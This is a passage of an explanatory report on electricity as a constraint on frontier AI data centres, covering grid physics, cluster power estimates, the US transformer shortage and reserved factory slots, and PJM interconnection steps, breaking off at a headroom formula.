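# Electric power as a limit on frontier AI data centres, and the risks of the ways around it

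## How electricity reaches an AI training cluster

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work together to train one AI model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are well suited to the arithmetic of machine learning. The largest AI data centres, the buildings that house these chips, can now draw more than a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Both the electricity and the equipment that delivers it have become hard to get quickly.

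### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the total amount it uses over a period of time. A kettle that draws 2 kilowatts (kW) uses 2 kilowatt-hours in an hour. Data centre developers mostly talk about power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), because power determines how big the cables and transformers have to be. National statistics give energy use, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site drawing a steady 100 MW for a year (8,760 hours) would use just under 0.9 TWh.

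Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because their draw falls during idle time and maintenance. The grid must still be able to supply the full amount if the site has a right to it.

### From the power station to the chip

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire, and power is voltage multiplied by current. A wire loses energy as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Raising the voltage tenfold delivers the same power with a tenth of the current, which cuts the loss to a hundredth. A transformer next to a power station's generator therefore raises the voltage from perhaps 20,000 volts to hundreds of thousands for transmission. A transformer is two coils of wire around an iron core, and the ratio of turns in the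 coils sets the ratio of the voltages. It works only with alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second.

At the data centre, the high-voltage line ends in a substation, a fenced yard where another large transformer brings the voltage back down to tens of thousands of volts. The electricity then passes through switchgear (cabinets of switches and circuit breakers), which divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off any part with a fault. Smaller transformers near the computer halls lower the voltage again. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports a 480-volt supply in a reference design for the newest racks from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips.

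The next component is the UPS, a battery system that powers the computers when the voltage sags or disappears. It typically lasts a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists a row of these generators beside a building, along with the substation and outdoor cooling equipment, among the signs that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images. Operators have often bought enough generator capacity to run the whole site at its peak, but Epoch finds that some now install much less, particularly at the largest AI sites.

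The last stage of delivery is inside the rack, a cabinet about as big as a large refrigerator. Power supplies there turn the alternating current into direct current at roughly 50 volts, and converters beside each chip lower it to about 1 volt. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current. A rack drawing 227 kW at 50 volts needs about 4,500 amps, so NVIDIA fits its racks with liquid-cooled metal bars that can carry up to 5,000. These large currents are one reason the industry is moving towards high-voltage direct current inside the building, a shift that the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes. The agency, which advises governments on energy, expects a single advanced rack to have the peak demand of 65 households by 2027.

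Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the power comes in. In NVIDIA's current design, liquid enters the rack at 45°C and flows through metal plates pressed against the chips. The warmed liquid then passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it to equipment outdoors. In many climates, that equipment can be just large radiators with fans. Hotter places, or hardware that needs colder liquid, require refrigeration machines or towers that evaporate water.

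Pumps, fans and refrigeration use electricity too, and transformers and UPS units lose some. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the site's total power by the power its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that every 100 MW of computing needs another 20 MW for everything else. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW and above; Epoch cites both figures. The relevant figure for sizing a grid connection is the peak PUE, which is somewhat higher than these averages over time because cooling needs the most power on hot afternoons.

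### Why supply must match demand every second

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so at every moment power stations or batteries have to supply as much power as customers are drawing.

Most power stations make electricity by spinning heavy rotors, and all the rotors on a connected grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. In North America, it is 60 hertz (Hz). When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes from the rotors' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When a large load suddenly disappears, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises. Automatic controls at the power stations correct small changes in frequency within seconds. Over the following minutes, the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across the region, tells power stations to produce more or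 less.

A fall in grid frequency of little more than 1% is enough to trigger deliberate blackouts for some customers, which protect the rest of the system from collapse. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the rules that seven US utilities and grid operators apply to big customers. Ameren, a utility in Missouri and Illinois, has relays that disconnect about a tenth of demand when frequency drops from the normal 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz, another tenth at 59.0 Hz and another at 58.7 Hz.

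Voltage is more local than frequency. A short circuit on one line pulls the voltage down for everyone nearby until breakers isolate it, usually within a fraction of a second. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central US, expects large loads to keep running as long as voltage stays within 10% of normal, and to tolerate deeper dips if they are short enough. Staying connected through such a disturbance is called ride-through. It matters because a data centre that switches to its UPS at the first dip removes its whole demand from the grid at once.

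Utilities and grid operators treat customers as special cases even at sizes that AI developers would consider small. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, and Southern Company, which serves much of the Southeast, both set the threshold at 50 MW. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sets it at 75 MW. Zahedi and colleagues report that Southern Company also forbids such customers to change their demand by more than 20 MW a minute in normal operation. This limit gives power stations time to adjust their output.

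### How much power a cluster needs

A simple formula gives the size of the load:

**site power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × PUE**

The server's share covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts that support each AI chip. At 1.4 kW per chip, the computers in a 100,000-chip cluster draw 140 MW. With a PUE of 1.2, the whole site draws 168 MW, more than twice ERCOT's threshold for a large load. Running at full power all year, the site would use about 1.5 TWh.

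The figure of 1.4 kW applies to the H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Newer hardware draws more. Lenovo Press lists a rack of 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's GB300 line at 135 kW, or about 1.9 kW per chip, with peaks up to 155 kW. For Vera Rubin, the generation that NVIDIA began shipping in 2026, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies cooling for 227 kW per rack of 72 GPUs. Since nearly all the power becomes heat, this implies a ceiling of about 3.2 kW per chip.

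The Vera Rubin number must be increased before it goes into the formula, because a cluster also contains storage and network equipment outside the GPU racks, for which Epoch adds 14%. With this addition, 100,000 Vera Rubin chips need 359 MW for computing and, at a PUE of 1.2, about 431 MW for the site. For companies other than the giant cloud providers, Epoch's default is a peak PUE of 1.4, which would raise the site's total to 503 MW.

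Supermicro's specifications provide a check on this estimate. The company sells the same hardware in blocks of 1,152 GPUs that each fit within 5 MW, which works out to 434 MW for 100,000 GPUs. The match is partly luck, since Supermicro does not list everything the 5 MW includes, but the estimate is evidently about the right size.

NVIDIA's specification gives a much lower figure of 250 MW for 100,000 Rubin GPUs, based on 40,000 in a 100 MW data centre. It assumes the use of NVIDIA's power-management system, which gives each rack less than its theoretical maximum and shifts power to where it is needed. NVIDIA says this fits up to 30% more GPUs into the same supply. That would reduce 431 MW to about 330, which explains only part of the difference. Some of the rest probably comes from Supermicro designing its cooling for the worst case, and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in a low number. A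 developer applying for a grid connection would be unwise to rely on the 250 MW figure.

A chip that draws more power can still use less power per unit of work. NVIDIA projects that Vera Rubin can train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the preceding generation needs. Developers have used such gains to build larger clusters rather than to reduce their electricity use. Epoch finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

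### Why the chips sit together

Splitting a training run across many sites is difficult, even though it would be easier to find 20 MW in each of twenty towns than 400 MW in one. A training run repeats the same kind of step many times. In each step, every chip does its share of the calculation, and then the chips exchange and combine their results before the next step starts. A slow connection anywhere can leave all the other chips waiting.

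Connections between chips get worse with distance, starting at the edge of the rack. In NVIDIA's specification, the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack exchange data with each other at 216 terabytes a second, over copper cables that work only across short distances. The connections leading out of the rack carry 32.4 terabytes a second, less than a sixth as much. To connect chips in different cities, the developer has to pay for long-distance optical fibre. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through the fibre, and this delay adds up when the chips have to exchange results at every training step.

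This is a strong preference rather than a physical necessity. OODAloop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, a trade-press brief, singles out Google as the company that has mastered training across several data centres. Inference, which means answering users' questions with a finished model, needs far less coordination and can run wherever there is power. Many large sites do both training and inference, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns against assuming that a whole site serves a single training run. Even so, developers keep building single sites of a gigawatt or more.

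### How large the sites are now

At the end of November 2026, the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, near Memphis. It belongs to xAI, an AI company that SpaceX has owned since February 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment has a power capacity of 1,246 MW. The next largest were Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

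These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which according to Epoch add 20–50%, so Colossus 2 would need between 1.5 and 1.9 GW at its peak. The figures are also outside estimates, which Epoch expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain. It changed during November, after Epoch's ranking of 6 November had put Colossus 2, at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. The largest site under construction that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of power for computing in 2028.

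Epoch's database covers 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. If the data centres run at 60–80% of capacity, they use 107 to 143 TWh of electricity a year. AI's total use is larger, because the database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity by Epoch's estimate, which has a wide margin of error.

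Data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and company software, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. Data centres' use grew by 17% that year, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA's latest projection, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, up from 950 TWh previously.

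A share of 2 or 3% is manageable for the world as a whole, but the demand is concentrated in ways that strain local grids. Of the sites that Epoch covers, 15 are in Texas and seven each are in Ohio and Virginia, and each large site needs as much power as a city at a single point on the grid.

### Who regulates the connection

In the US, several bodies share responsibility for what happens at that point. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards, which in the US need FERC's approval. Grid operators, such as PJM in the eastern US and ERCOT in Texas, balance supply and demand in their regions from minute to minute and run the wholesale markets. State regulators, usually called public utility commissions, set the rates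 that local utilities charge and decide which utility investments customers pay for.

### Fast buildings and slow grids

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A large transformer can take longer than that to arrive, and a connection to the high-voltage grid can take longer still. Epoch puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. If that hardware stays useful for five years, a gigawatt of it loses about $5 billion in value for each year it sits idle without electricity. A developer facing such a delay can therefore pay a great deal for a faster supply and still save money.

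One way to secure electrical equipment is to reserve transformers, switchgear and turbines from manufacturers well before a particular site needs them. This helps the companies that reserve first but makes others wait longer.

The other is on-site generation, usually with natural gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plant to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks had started clearing land or building. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports from an industry summit that on-site plants are turning from backup into permanent infrastructure. Even so, Epoch observes that sites which start on their own power almost always connect to the grid at some point, and the IEA finds that most data centres would prefer a grid connection.

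A site that relies on its own gas plant cannot draw on other power stations when a machine breaks down or demand jumps, so it needs spare generating capacity of its own. The IEA calculates that reliable supply takes 30–70% more generating capacity than the load. The 431 MW Vera Rubin cluster would therefore need 560 to 730 MW. Gas turbines are also in short supply after orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is necessarily the faster way to power large numbers of data centres.

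## The transformer shortage and the rush to reserve factory capacity

In 2020, an American utility could expect to receive a transformer within months of ordering it. By 2024 the wait could be two to four years, according to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by executives who advise the US president. Demand had outgrown the factories for reasons well beyond AI. Utilities were replacing transformers near the end of their lives, and solar farms need a lot of transformer capacity for the energy they produce. A solar farm that averages 18% of its maximum output needs five times the transformer capacity of a conventional plant running at 90% to deliver the same energy over a year.

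Data centres have been adding demand to a market that was already tight. Their purchases of electrical equipment have risen 80% since 2025, according to the supplier Hubbell (Penrod, 2026).

### Which transformers are scarce

Transformers at power stations are called generator step-up transformers, and a data centre with its own gas plant usually needs some too. Those in substations are called large power transformers. The much smaller ones beside the computer halls are usually pad-mounted transformers, which sit in steel cabinets on concrete slabs. These are a type of distribution transformer, a class that makes up nearly 98% of US transformer demand by number of units, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles*.

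Most of the statistics that circulate about this market come from Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm. The demand and price figures below are its estimates, as reported in POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The wait time given for pad-mounted units is based on one contractor's orders. The law firm Foley & Lardner, which reports it, warns that those orders are not a national survey.

| Type | Growth in US demand, 2019–2025 | Price rise since 2019 | Wait |
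|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers in substations | 116% | 77% | 128 weeks (second quarter of 2025) |
| Generator step-up transformers | 274% | 45% | 143 weeks (second quarter of 2025) |
| Distribution transformers | 34% | up to 95% | 40–65 weeks for pad-mounted units (2026) |

Demand for generator step-up units nearly quadrupled, rising 274%. Distribution transformers have become easier to get since 2023, when waits peaked above 100 weeks, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin. This is partly because utilities stockpiled small pole-mounted units, as Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* describes, and then ordered fewer. Buyers cannot stockpile large transformers in the same way.

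### How a factory builds a large transformer

The biggest transformers are the size of a two-storey house and weigh as much as 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Manufacturers start with the core, a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. This steel is iron with about 3% silicon, rolled and heated so that its crystals line up in one direction. The magnetic field in the core reverses 120 times a second on a 60 Hz grid, and because the crystals are aligned, little energy is lost in the reversals. A coating on each sheet stops stray currents from circulating through the stack and heating it.

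Skilled workers hand-wind the copper coils that go around the core, according to an S&P Global interview with Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker (*No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand*, 2026). Paper insulates the turns from each other. Damp paper insulates badly, so the factory dries the whole assembly under vacuum before lowering it into a steel tank and filling the tank with oil. The oil adds insulation and carries heat to radiators on the outside. Insulated columns called bushings take the high-voltage conductors through the tank wall. The bushings alone can take two years to obtain, according to Patel's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026).

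Engineers then test the finished transformer. They check its voltage ratio, measure its losses, run it until its temperature settles and apply surges that imitate lightning. If it fails, the factory has to open the tank and repair it.

Few orders for large transformers are alike. The buyer specifies the voltages, the capacity, the electrical behaviour during a fault and often the dimensions, since the unit may have to fit an existing foundation or pass under a particular railway bridge. Andre Pereira, who manages transformer research at the US Energy Department, puts the average at about 1.3 transformers per design in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (2026).

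### Why output grows slowly

Past busts have made manufacturers cautious about expanding. Those that expanded during the housing boom of 2004–2007 suffered badly in the financial crisis that followed, and the National Infrastructure Advisory Council found that the memory of this still discouraged them from adding capacity. Demand for grid equipment was then flat for about a decade, and some factories closed. Schierenbeck says Hitachi Energy now adds capacity only where customers have already committed to buy the output.

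The specialised equipment for a transformer plant takes two to four years to arrive, a Hitachi Energy executive told pv magazine for *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck*. A company that wants to expand also needs people who can wind coils and design transformers to order. Manufacturers told the Council that a lack of workers was one of their biggest obstacles, in part because many plants are in rural areas with few people to hire. Custom design also slows production, and one large manufacturer thought that standard models would raise the output of its existing plants "by a significant factor".

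Transformer production also depends on grain-oriented steel, which only one US mill makes, Cleveland-Cliffs' Butler Works in Pennsylvania (McCormick, 2026, *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential*). The mill is receiving millions of dollars to expand its output (WPXI, 2026, *Butler steel mill gets millions of dollars to boost production of material*). More steel may not be enough. *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026) argues that a modern grid needs more modern grades. *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon, 2026) also calls for investment in higher-quality steel, along with a second domestic supplier. Imports could fill the gap, but US tariffs have raised the prices of foreign steel, copper and finished transformers.

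Federal efficiency rules have added another uncertainty for anyone considering a rival mill. The first version of a rule for distribution transformers favoured cores made of amorphous steel, a different material. The Energy Department softened the rule in April 2024 and was reconsidering it in August 2026.

Domestic output is so limited that imports made up an estimated 80% of the country's power transformer supply in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. Mexico was a major source, and some buyers have turned to Chinese-made units despite fears of hidden back doors.

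### How long the wait is now

The two most quoted waiting times for transformers are out of date. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) gave averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up units in the second quarter of 2025, though POWER Magazine and others report the second figure as 144. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* still called 128 weeks the current average in July 2026, as did Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* in August 2026.

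Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* put the average wait for a transformer at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. The steep climb was therefore over before the 2025 survey, in which the wait for power transformers had fallen by ten weeks from the previous quarter.

In January 2026, Hitachi Energy's customers were waiting up to 40 months for large transformers. In May, a PwC consultant told Reuters that the wait for some high-capacity units had reached four years (*US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots*, 2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. The trade publication Power Peak Digest, reporting on Rystad's research, gives two to three years for North America and adds that waits and prices had largely stopped rising over the previous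 year. Buyers in late 2026 can therefore reasonably plan for a wait of two to three years for a large unit, with a risk of four.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation unit of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. He thinks utilities wait because their approved-supplier lists exclude less familiar factories. Tarver earns a 12–15% commission on such sales, and the magazine could not confirm his claim, but it is consistent with the wide ranges reported for delivery times. Analysts also suspect that some customers book capacity with several manufacturers at once, which would make the queue look longer than it is.

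### Prices and the sellers' interests

Estimates of the price rise depend on the period and the type of transformer. An engineer at the contractor Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that prices had risen about 80% over five years. In *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain*, a post for the Energy Department, Jereza (2026) says some transformers cost four to nine times what they did five years ago. Those must be extreme cases.

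In its June 2024 draft, the Council had already reported that prices had risen 80% since the start of the pandemic. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come before the largest AI sites were under construction. Data centres may have kept prices high, but they cannot have caused the whole increase.

Steel and copper explain only part of the rise in transformer prices. Wood Mackenzie finds that manufacturers' margins on power transformers have increased fourfold because buyers have so few alternatives. That gives manufacturers a reason to stress how scarce their product is and how early customers should order. In *I help manage one of the world’s most constrained supply chains* (Edmonds, 2026), for example, a Hitachi Energy manager advises companies to place orders while they are still designing their projects. This is sensible for a buyer who fears missing a production slot, but it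 also fills Hitachi Energy's order book. The industry probably did not invent the shortage, since the Energy Department and other independent sources also report long waits, but manufacturers' statements about how long it will last deserve some suspicion.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a campus with a load of 1 GW (1,000 MW). Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), voltage multiplied by current, because all the current heats the coils, including any that does no useful work. The power factor is the share of the MVA that does useful work. At a power factor of 0.95, the campus needs 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,050 MVA.

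Four 300 MVA transformers provide 1,200 MVA. If one failed, the remaining 900 MVA could carry only 855 MW, so the developer buys a fifth as a spare. The campus also needs about 350 pad-mounted transformers, assuming 3 MVA each and no spares, but these arrive sooner.

The developer orders the large transformers at the start of January 2026 and begins construction at the same time. The buildings take 12 to 18 months, so they are ready between January and July 2027. If the wait for transformers is 128 weeks, they arrive in the middle of June 2028, at least 11 months after the buildings are ready. The table shows how much this gap depends on the assumed wait.

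| Assumed wait | Delivery | Delay after an 18-month build |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Rystad Energy's minimum for the largest units) | January 2028 | 6 months |
| 128 weeks (Wood Mackenzie's average for 2025) | June 2028 | 11 months |
| 40 months (Hitachi Energy's maximum) | May 2029 | 22 months |
| 4 years (PwC's maximum) | January 2030 | 30 months |

If the developer could get Tarver's lead time of 12 to 14 months, the transformers would not delay the project. Global Data Center Hub allows about two years for construction rather than 18 months, which would shrink every gap by six months. At the average lead time of 128 weeks, the developer would have had to order the transformers in January 2025, a year before breaking ground, to have them ready for an 18-month build.

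The transformers cost little compared with the value lost by waiting for them. Recent European contracts for units of 50–100 MVA came to $30,000–35,000 per MVA, according to Power Peak Digest. At that rate, the five machines would cost about $50 million. A 2024 Asia Business Daily headline, *'20 to 40 Billion Won per Unit' but Can't Buy*, implies a price of up to $29 million each for the highest-voltage Korean units, or $145 million for five. At the $5 billion a year estimated earlier, a gigawatt of idle AI hardware loses about $14 million in value a day. Paying double for the transformers would therefore be worthwhile if it shortened the wait by at least 4 days at the European price, or 11 days at the top Korean price.

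### Reserved slots and bulk orders

This is why developers are reserving factory capacity. A factory can build only so many large transformers a year, and it sells that capacity as production slots. Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that developers often pay large premiums or buy slots well in advance, sometimes without a specific project in mind. Utilities have also begun to buy slots before their projects are approved. A buyer can settle the exact design later, so a slot is useful even when the site is still uncertain.

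Bigger customers sign framework agreements, which commit them to a volume over several years instead of to individual projects. Hitachi Energy uses both these and capacity reservation contracts to decide where to expand. Manufacturers told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council that European utilities had already reserved much of the available capacity through commitments of 5 to 10 years. Most US utilities had no such contracts. They found it hard to predict which sizes they would need, and state regulators might object to spending on equipment not assigned to a project.

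Technology companies have been in this market since at least 2024. By May of that year, HD Hyundai Electric of South Korea had sold its output through 2026 and was bidding for a large order from a company that the Korean press identified only as one of Google, Meta and Amazon. Sometimes a utility buys on a data centre's behalf. Another Korean manufacturer, LS Electric, has a $312 million contract with a US utility for 525-kilovolt transformers that will serve a large data centre in the Southeast between 2027 and 2029.

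Two well-publicised deals are weaker evidence of hoarding than they appear. One is the wider partnership with Siemens Energy that Amazon (2026) announced in April 2026. The firm part makes Amazon's cloud division a strategic supplier of computing services to Siemens Energy. Siemens Energy will also continue to build complete substations for Amazon's data centres, and the companies will "explore" large-scale generation and other equipment. Amazon did not say how many transformers were involved or mention reserved factory slots, though the companies may have agreed such terms privately.

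In the other deal, ON.energy ordered 5 GW of transformers from the manufacturer Prolec GE in December 2025. ON.energy, which sells battery systems that protect AI data centres, called it the largest dedicated transformer deal in the country. The order is for three-phase pad-mounted units to go with those batteries, so it neither shortens the wait for a 300 MVA substation transformer nor takes factory slots that a utility would need for one. However, ON.energy is competing for pad-mounted units with factories and vehicle-charging sites, and Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of these units to get worse.

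### Standard designs, refurbished units and new factories

Some buyers reduce the wait by giving up custom design. Kaufmann Electric, a German substation builder, uses one transformer design that suits about 80% of its projects, which shortens planning and the wait for components. Others refurbish old transformers to use until new ones arrive. The US Energy Department plans to spend up to $375 million on a programme that promotes both approaches and supports domestic suppliers. Jereza expects the programme to cut lead times by up to 10%, or about 13 weeks from an average of 128.

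New factories should help more, though slowly. Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer plants since 2023. Siemens Energy's plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, should start production in early 2027 and eventually make 57 large units a year. If all of them were suitable, a year's output would supply eleven campuses like the one in the example. Hitachi Energy's plant in South Boston, Virginia, is due in 2028, and the company expects it to be the largest US plant for large power transformers. Hitachi has also announced a $528 million plant in Mississippi for 2029, but *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) gives that plant's range as 10 to 160 MVA, which is too small for the example campus's main transformers.

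Forecasts differ on how soon the factory expansions will ease the shortage. Gordon thinks it will probably last through 2030, and Burns & McDonnell doubts that the expansions will end it within five years. Rystad is more hopeful, counting nearly 200,000 MVA of new manufacturing capacity due worldwide in 2026 and seeing signs that the longest waits could ease as more plants open by 2028.

In a November 2026 study, Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University modelled the supply of copper, steel and other materials. They project that if electricity demand grows quickly, the US will be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030, or about 25% short if trade is severely disrupted. With modest growth in demand, transformer supply would keep up (Tuddenham 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). These results are hard to reconcile with Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the supply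 of power transformers already fell 30% short of demand in 2025. The two teams probably count supply differently, and neither team's figures measure how many projects went without a transformer.

### Whether utilities are losing their spares

Dvorkin and Yao attribute up to two-thirds of the expected shortfall in grid equipment to data centres. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the most and asks whether that will be "a mom-and-pop utility or a big data center corporation". In an interview for *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin predicted higher bills and more frequent, possibly longer, power cuts as utilities run old transformers past their service life.

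Parts of this chain are well supported. A 2020 government study found that the average large power transformer in the US was 38 years old, close to or beyond its design life. Transformer prices have risen, and utilities pass their costs on to customers. The campus example shows how much more a developer can afford to pay for speed. The last step, in which a lost factory slot leads to a longer blackout, is still a forecast. The Council named utilities that had warned of delays because they lacked transformers, including CPS Energy in San Antonio and Portland General Electric in Oregon. But those warnings concerned new construction, and Portland General Electric's dates from 2022, before the current surge in AI building.

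Utilities are most exposed to the shortage when a transformer fails, because they keep few spares. Large transformers are too expensive and too specialised to store in quantity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America's Grid*. A utility without a spare has to order a replacement, and it may wait years if other customers have reserved the factory's production slots. Data centre developers can therefore cause this harm by reserving factory capacity, without buying any utility's spares. Stopping a developer from buying an extra transformer would seldom help a utility, because that transformer would probably not fit the utility's substation.

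The Council proposed a transformer reserve with the federal government as buyer of last resort. The government would buy common types whenever factories ran short of orders and release them in a shortage, which would also protect manufacturers from the next bust. Gordon thinks a useful government reserve would be very difficult to create because transformers vary so much, and prefers to help small utilities join the industry's existing sharing schemes. Under the Council's plan, the government also couldn't start buying now, because factories already have years of orders.

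### Repeated flaws and weaker tests

Standard designs would make spares easier to share, but they would also repeat any design error in more machines. When a factory makes an average of 1.3 units per design, an error in the insulation or cooling affects one or two machines. The campus in the example has five identical transformers, so the spare would share any design flaw with the unit it replaces. An order on the scale of ON.energy's could put one design into data centres across the country. This risk is an inference from how the equipment is made and bought, and no fleet-wide failure is known so far. Buyers can reduce it by running the first unit under heavy load before accepting the rest, or by splitting the order between two manufacturers, though the units would then be less interchangeable.

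A desperate buyer might also accept a transformer that a more patient one would reject. Skipping the factory tests would save only days or weeks in a wait of years. The greater temptation is to accept a unit that tested poorly, because sending it back for repair could delay the whole campus. Buying from an unfamiliar factory carries a similar risk. Tarver regards utilities' qualification rules as the real bottleneck, but some of those rules exist to catch bad equipment, and POWER Magazine notes that utilities have legitimate reasons for their testing requirements.

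It is unknown whether standards have slipped. The market surveys track waits, prices and trade, which would not show a decline in standards. Detecting one would require comparing rates of test failure and early breakdown between units ordered before and after 2020. Many of the transformers ordered in the rush have yet to be delivered, and a weakness in the insulation can take years to show.

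## Waiting for a grid connection in the PJM region

A developer that has secured its transformers still needs a utility to connect them to the grid. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. According to PJM (2026), its territory has the world's largest concentration of data centre load.

Two shortages can delay a 500 MW site in the PJM region. The region may lack the lines and substations to carry power to the site, or the power stations to supply it when demand peaks. A new substation does not fix a lack of power stations, so it matters which shortage a reform is meant to address.

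### A 500 MW request, step by step

The developer applies to the local utility. PJM keeps no queue for large loads, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). The application gives the location, the maximum load and a ramp schedule, for example 100 MW in the first year and 500 MW by the third. At this stage the utility mainly checks whether the project is real, so it asks about land and money. Once a year, utilities also tell PJM which large loads they expect. PJM judges how likely these loads are to appear, then adds them to its demand forecast. Twelve utilities presented their requests on 29 September 2026.

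The studies then test whether the network can carry the load. Engineers add the data centre to a computer model of the grid and remove lines and transformers one at a time, because the real grid has to survive the loss of any one of them. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 400 MW, feed an area that already uses 200 MW. With the data centre, the area would need 700 MW, which the two lines could share. If one line failed, the other would have to carry all 700 MW, so the area needs a third line. The engineers also check that voltage stays within limits. PJM puts the current timeline for its studies at two years in *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). Some of that time goes on repeated work, because one developer's withdrawal can change the results for others nearby.

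The utility then asks for financial commitments to test whether the developer will still be there when the equipment arrives. *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), reports that developers often have to post security deposits or large letters of credit, which are a bank's promise to pay if the developer does not. Others sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for an agreed amount of power whether or not they use it. In 2026, the data centre company Switch arranged a letter-of-credit facility worth several billion dollars for such obligations. The utility often pays no penalty if it delivers late.

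Construction comes last, and a customer that wants full firm service probably has to wait for every network upgrade it needs, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A new line may need land rights and state permits.

In a scenario SemiAnalysis describes, a utility tells a developer that it can supply 500 MW in 2027, then later says that it can deliver only in 2029 because it cannot get transformers, breakers or sometimes network upgrades any sooner. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that all data centre operators have seen this happen. That is probably an exaggeration, and they name no utility.

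The dates are plausible, though. If a developer applied in January 2025 and the studies took two years, the utility would order its transformers in January 2027. At the average wait of 128 weeks, they would arrive in June 2029. If the utility had ordered them on the day of the application, they would have arrived in June 2027. Most of the delay may therefore come from doing the steps one after another. Ordering earlier would risk objections from state regulators.

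Once everything is in place, the utility tests the protective relays and meters, connects the site to the live network and lets the load rise in stages. This step, called energisation, is quick compared with the earlier ones, though PJM has also proposed ride-through rules that new data centres would have to meet.

### Whether there are enough power stations

A site can have all the wires it needs in a region that is short of generating capacity. Planners measure this with headroom, the capacity left over after a region has covered its own peak and a safety reserve:

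**headroom = accredited capacity − forecast peak demand − required reserve**

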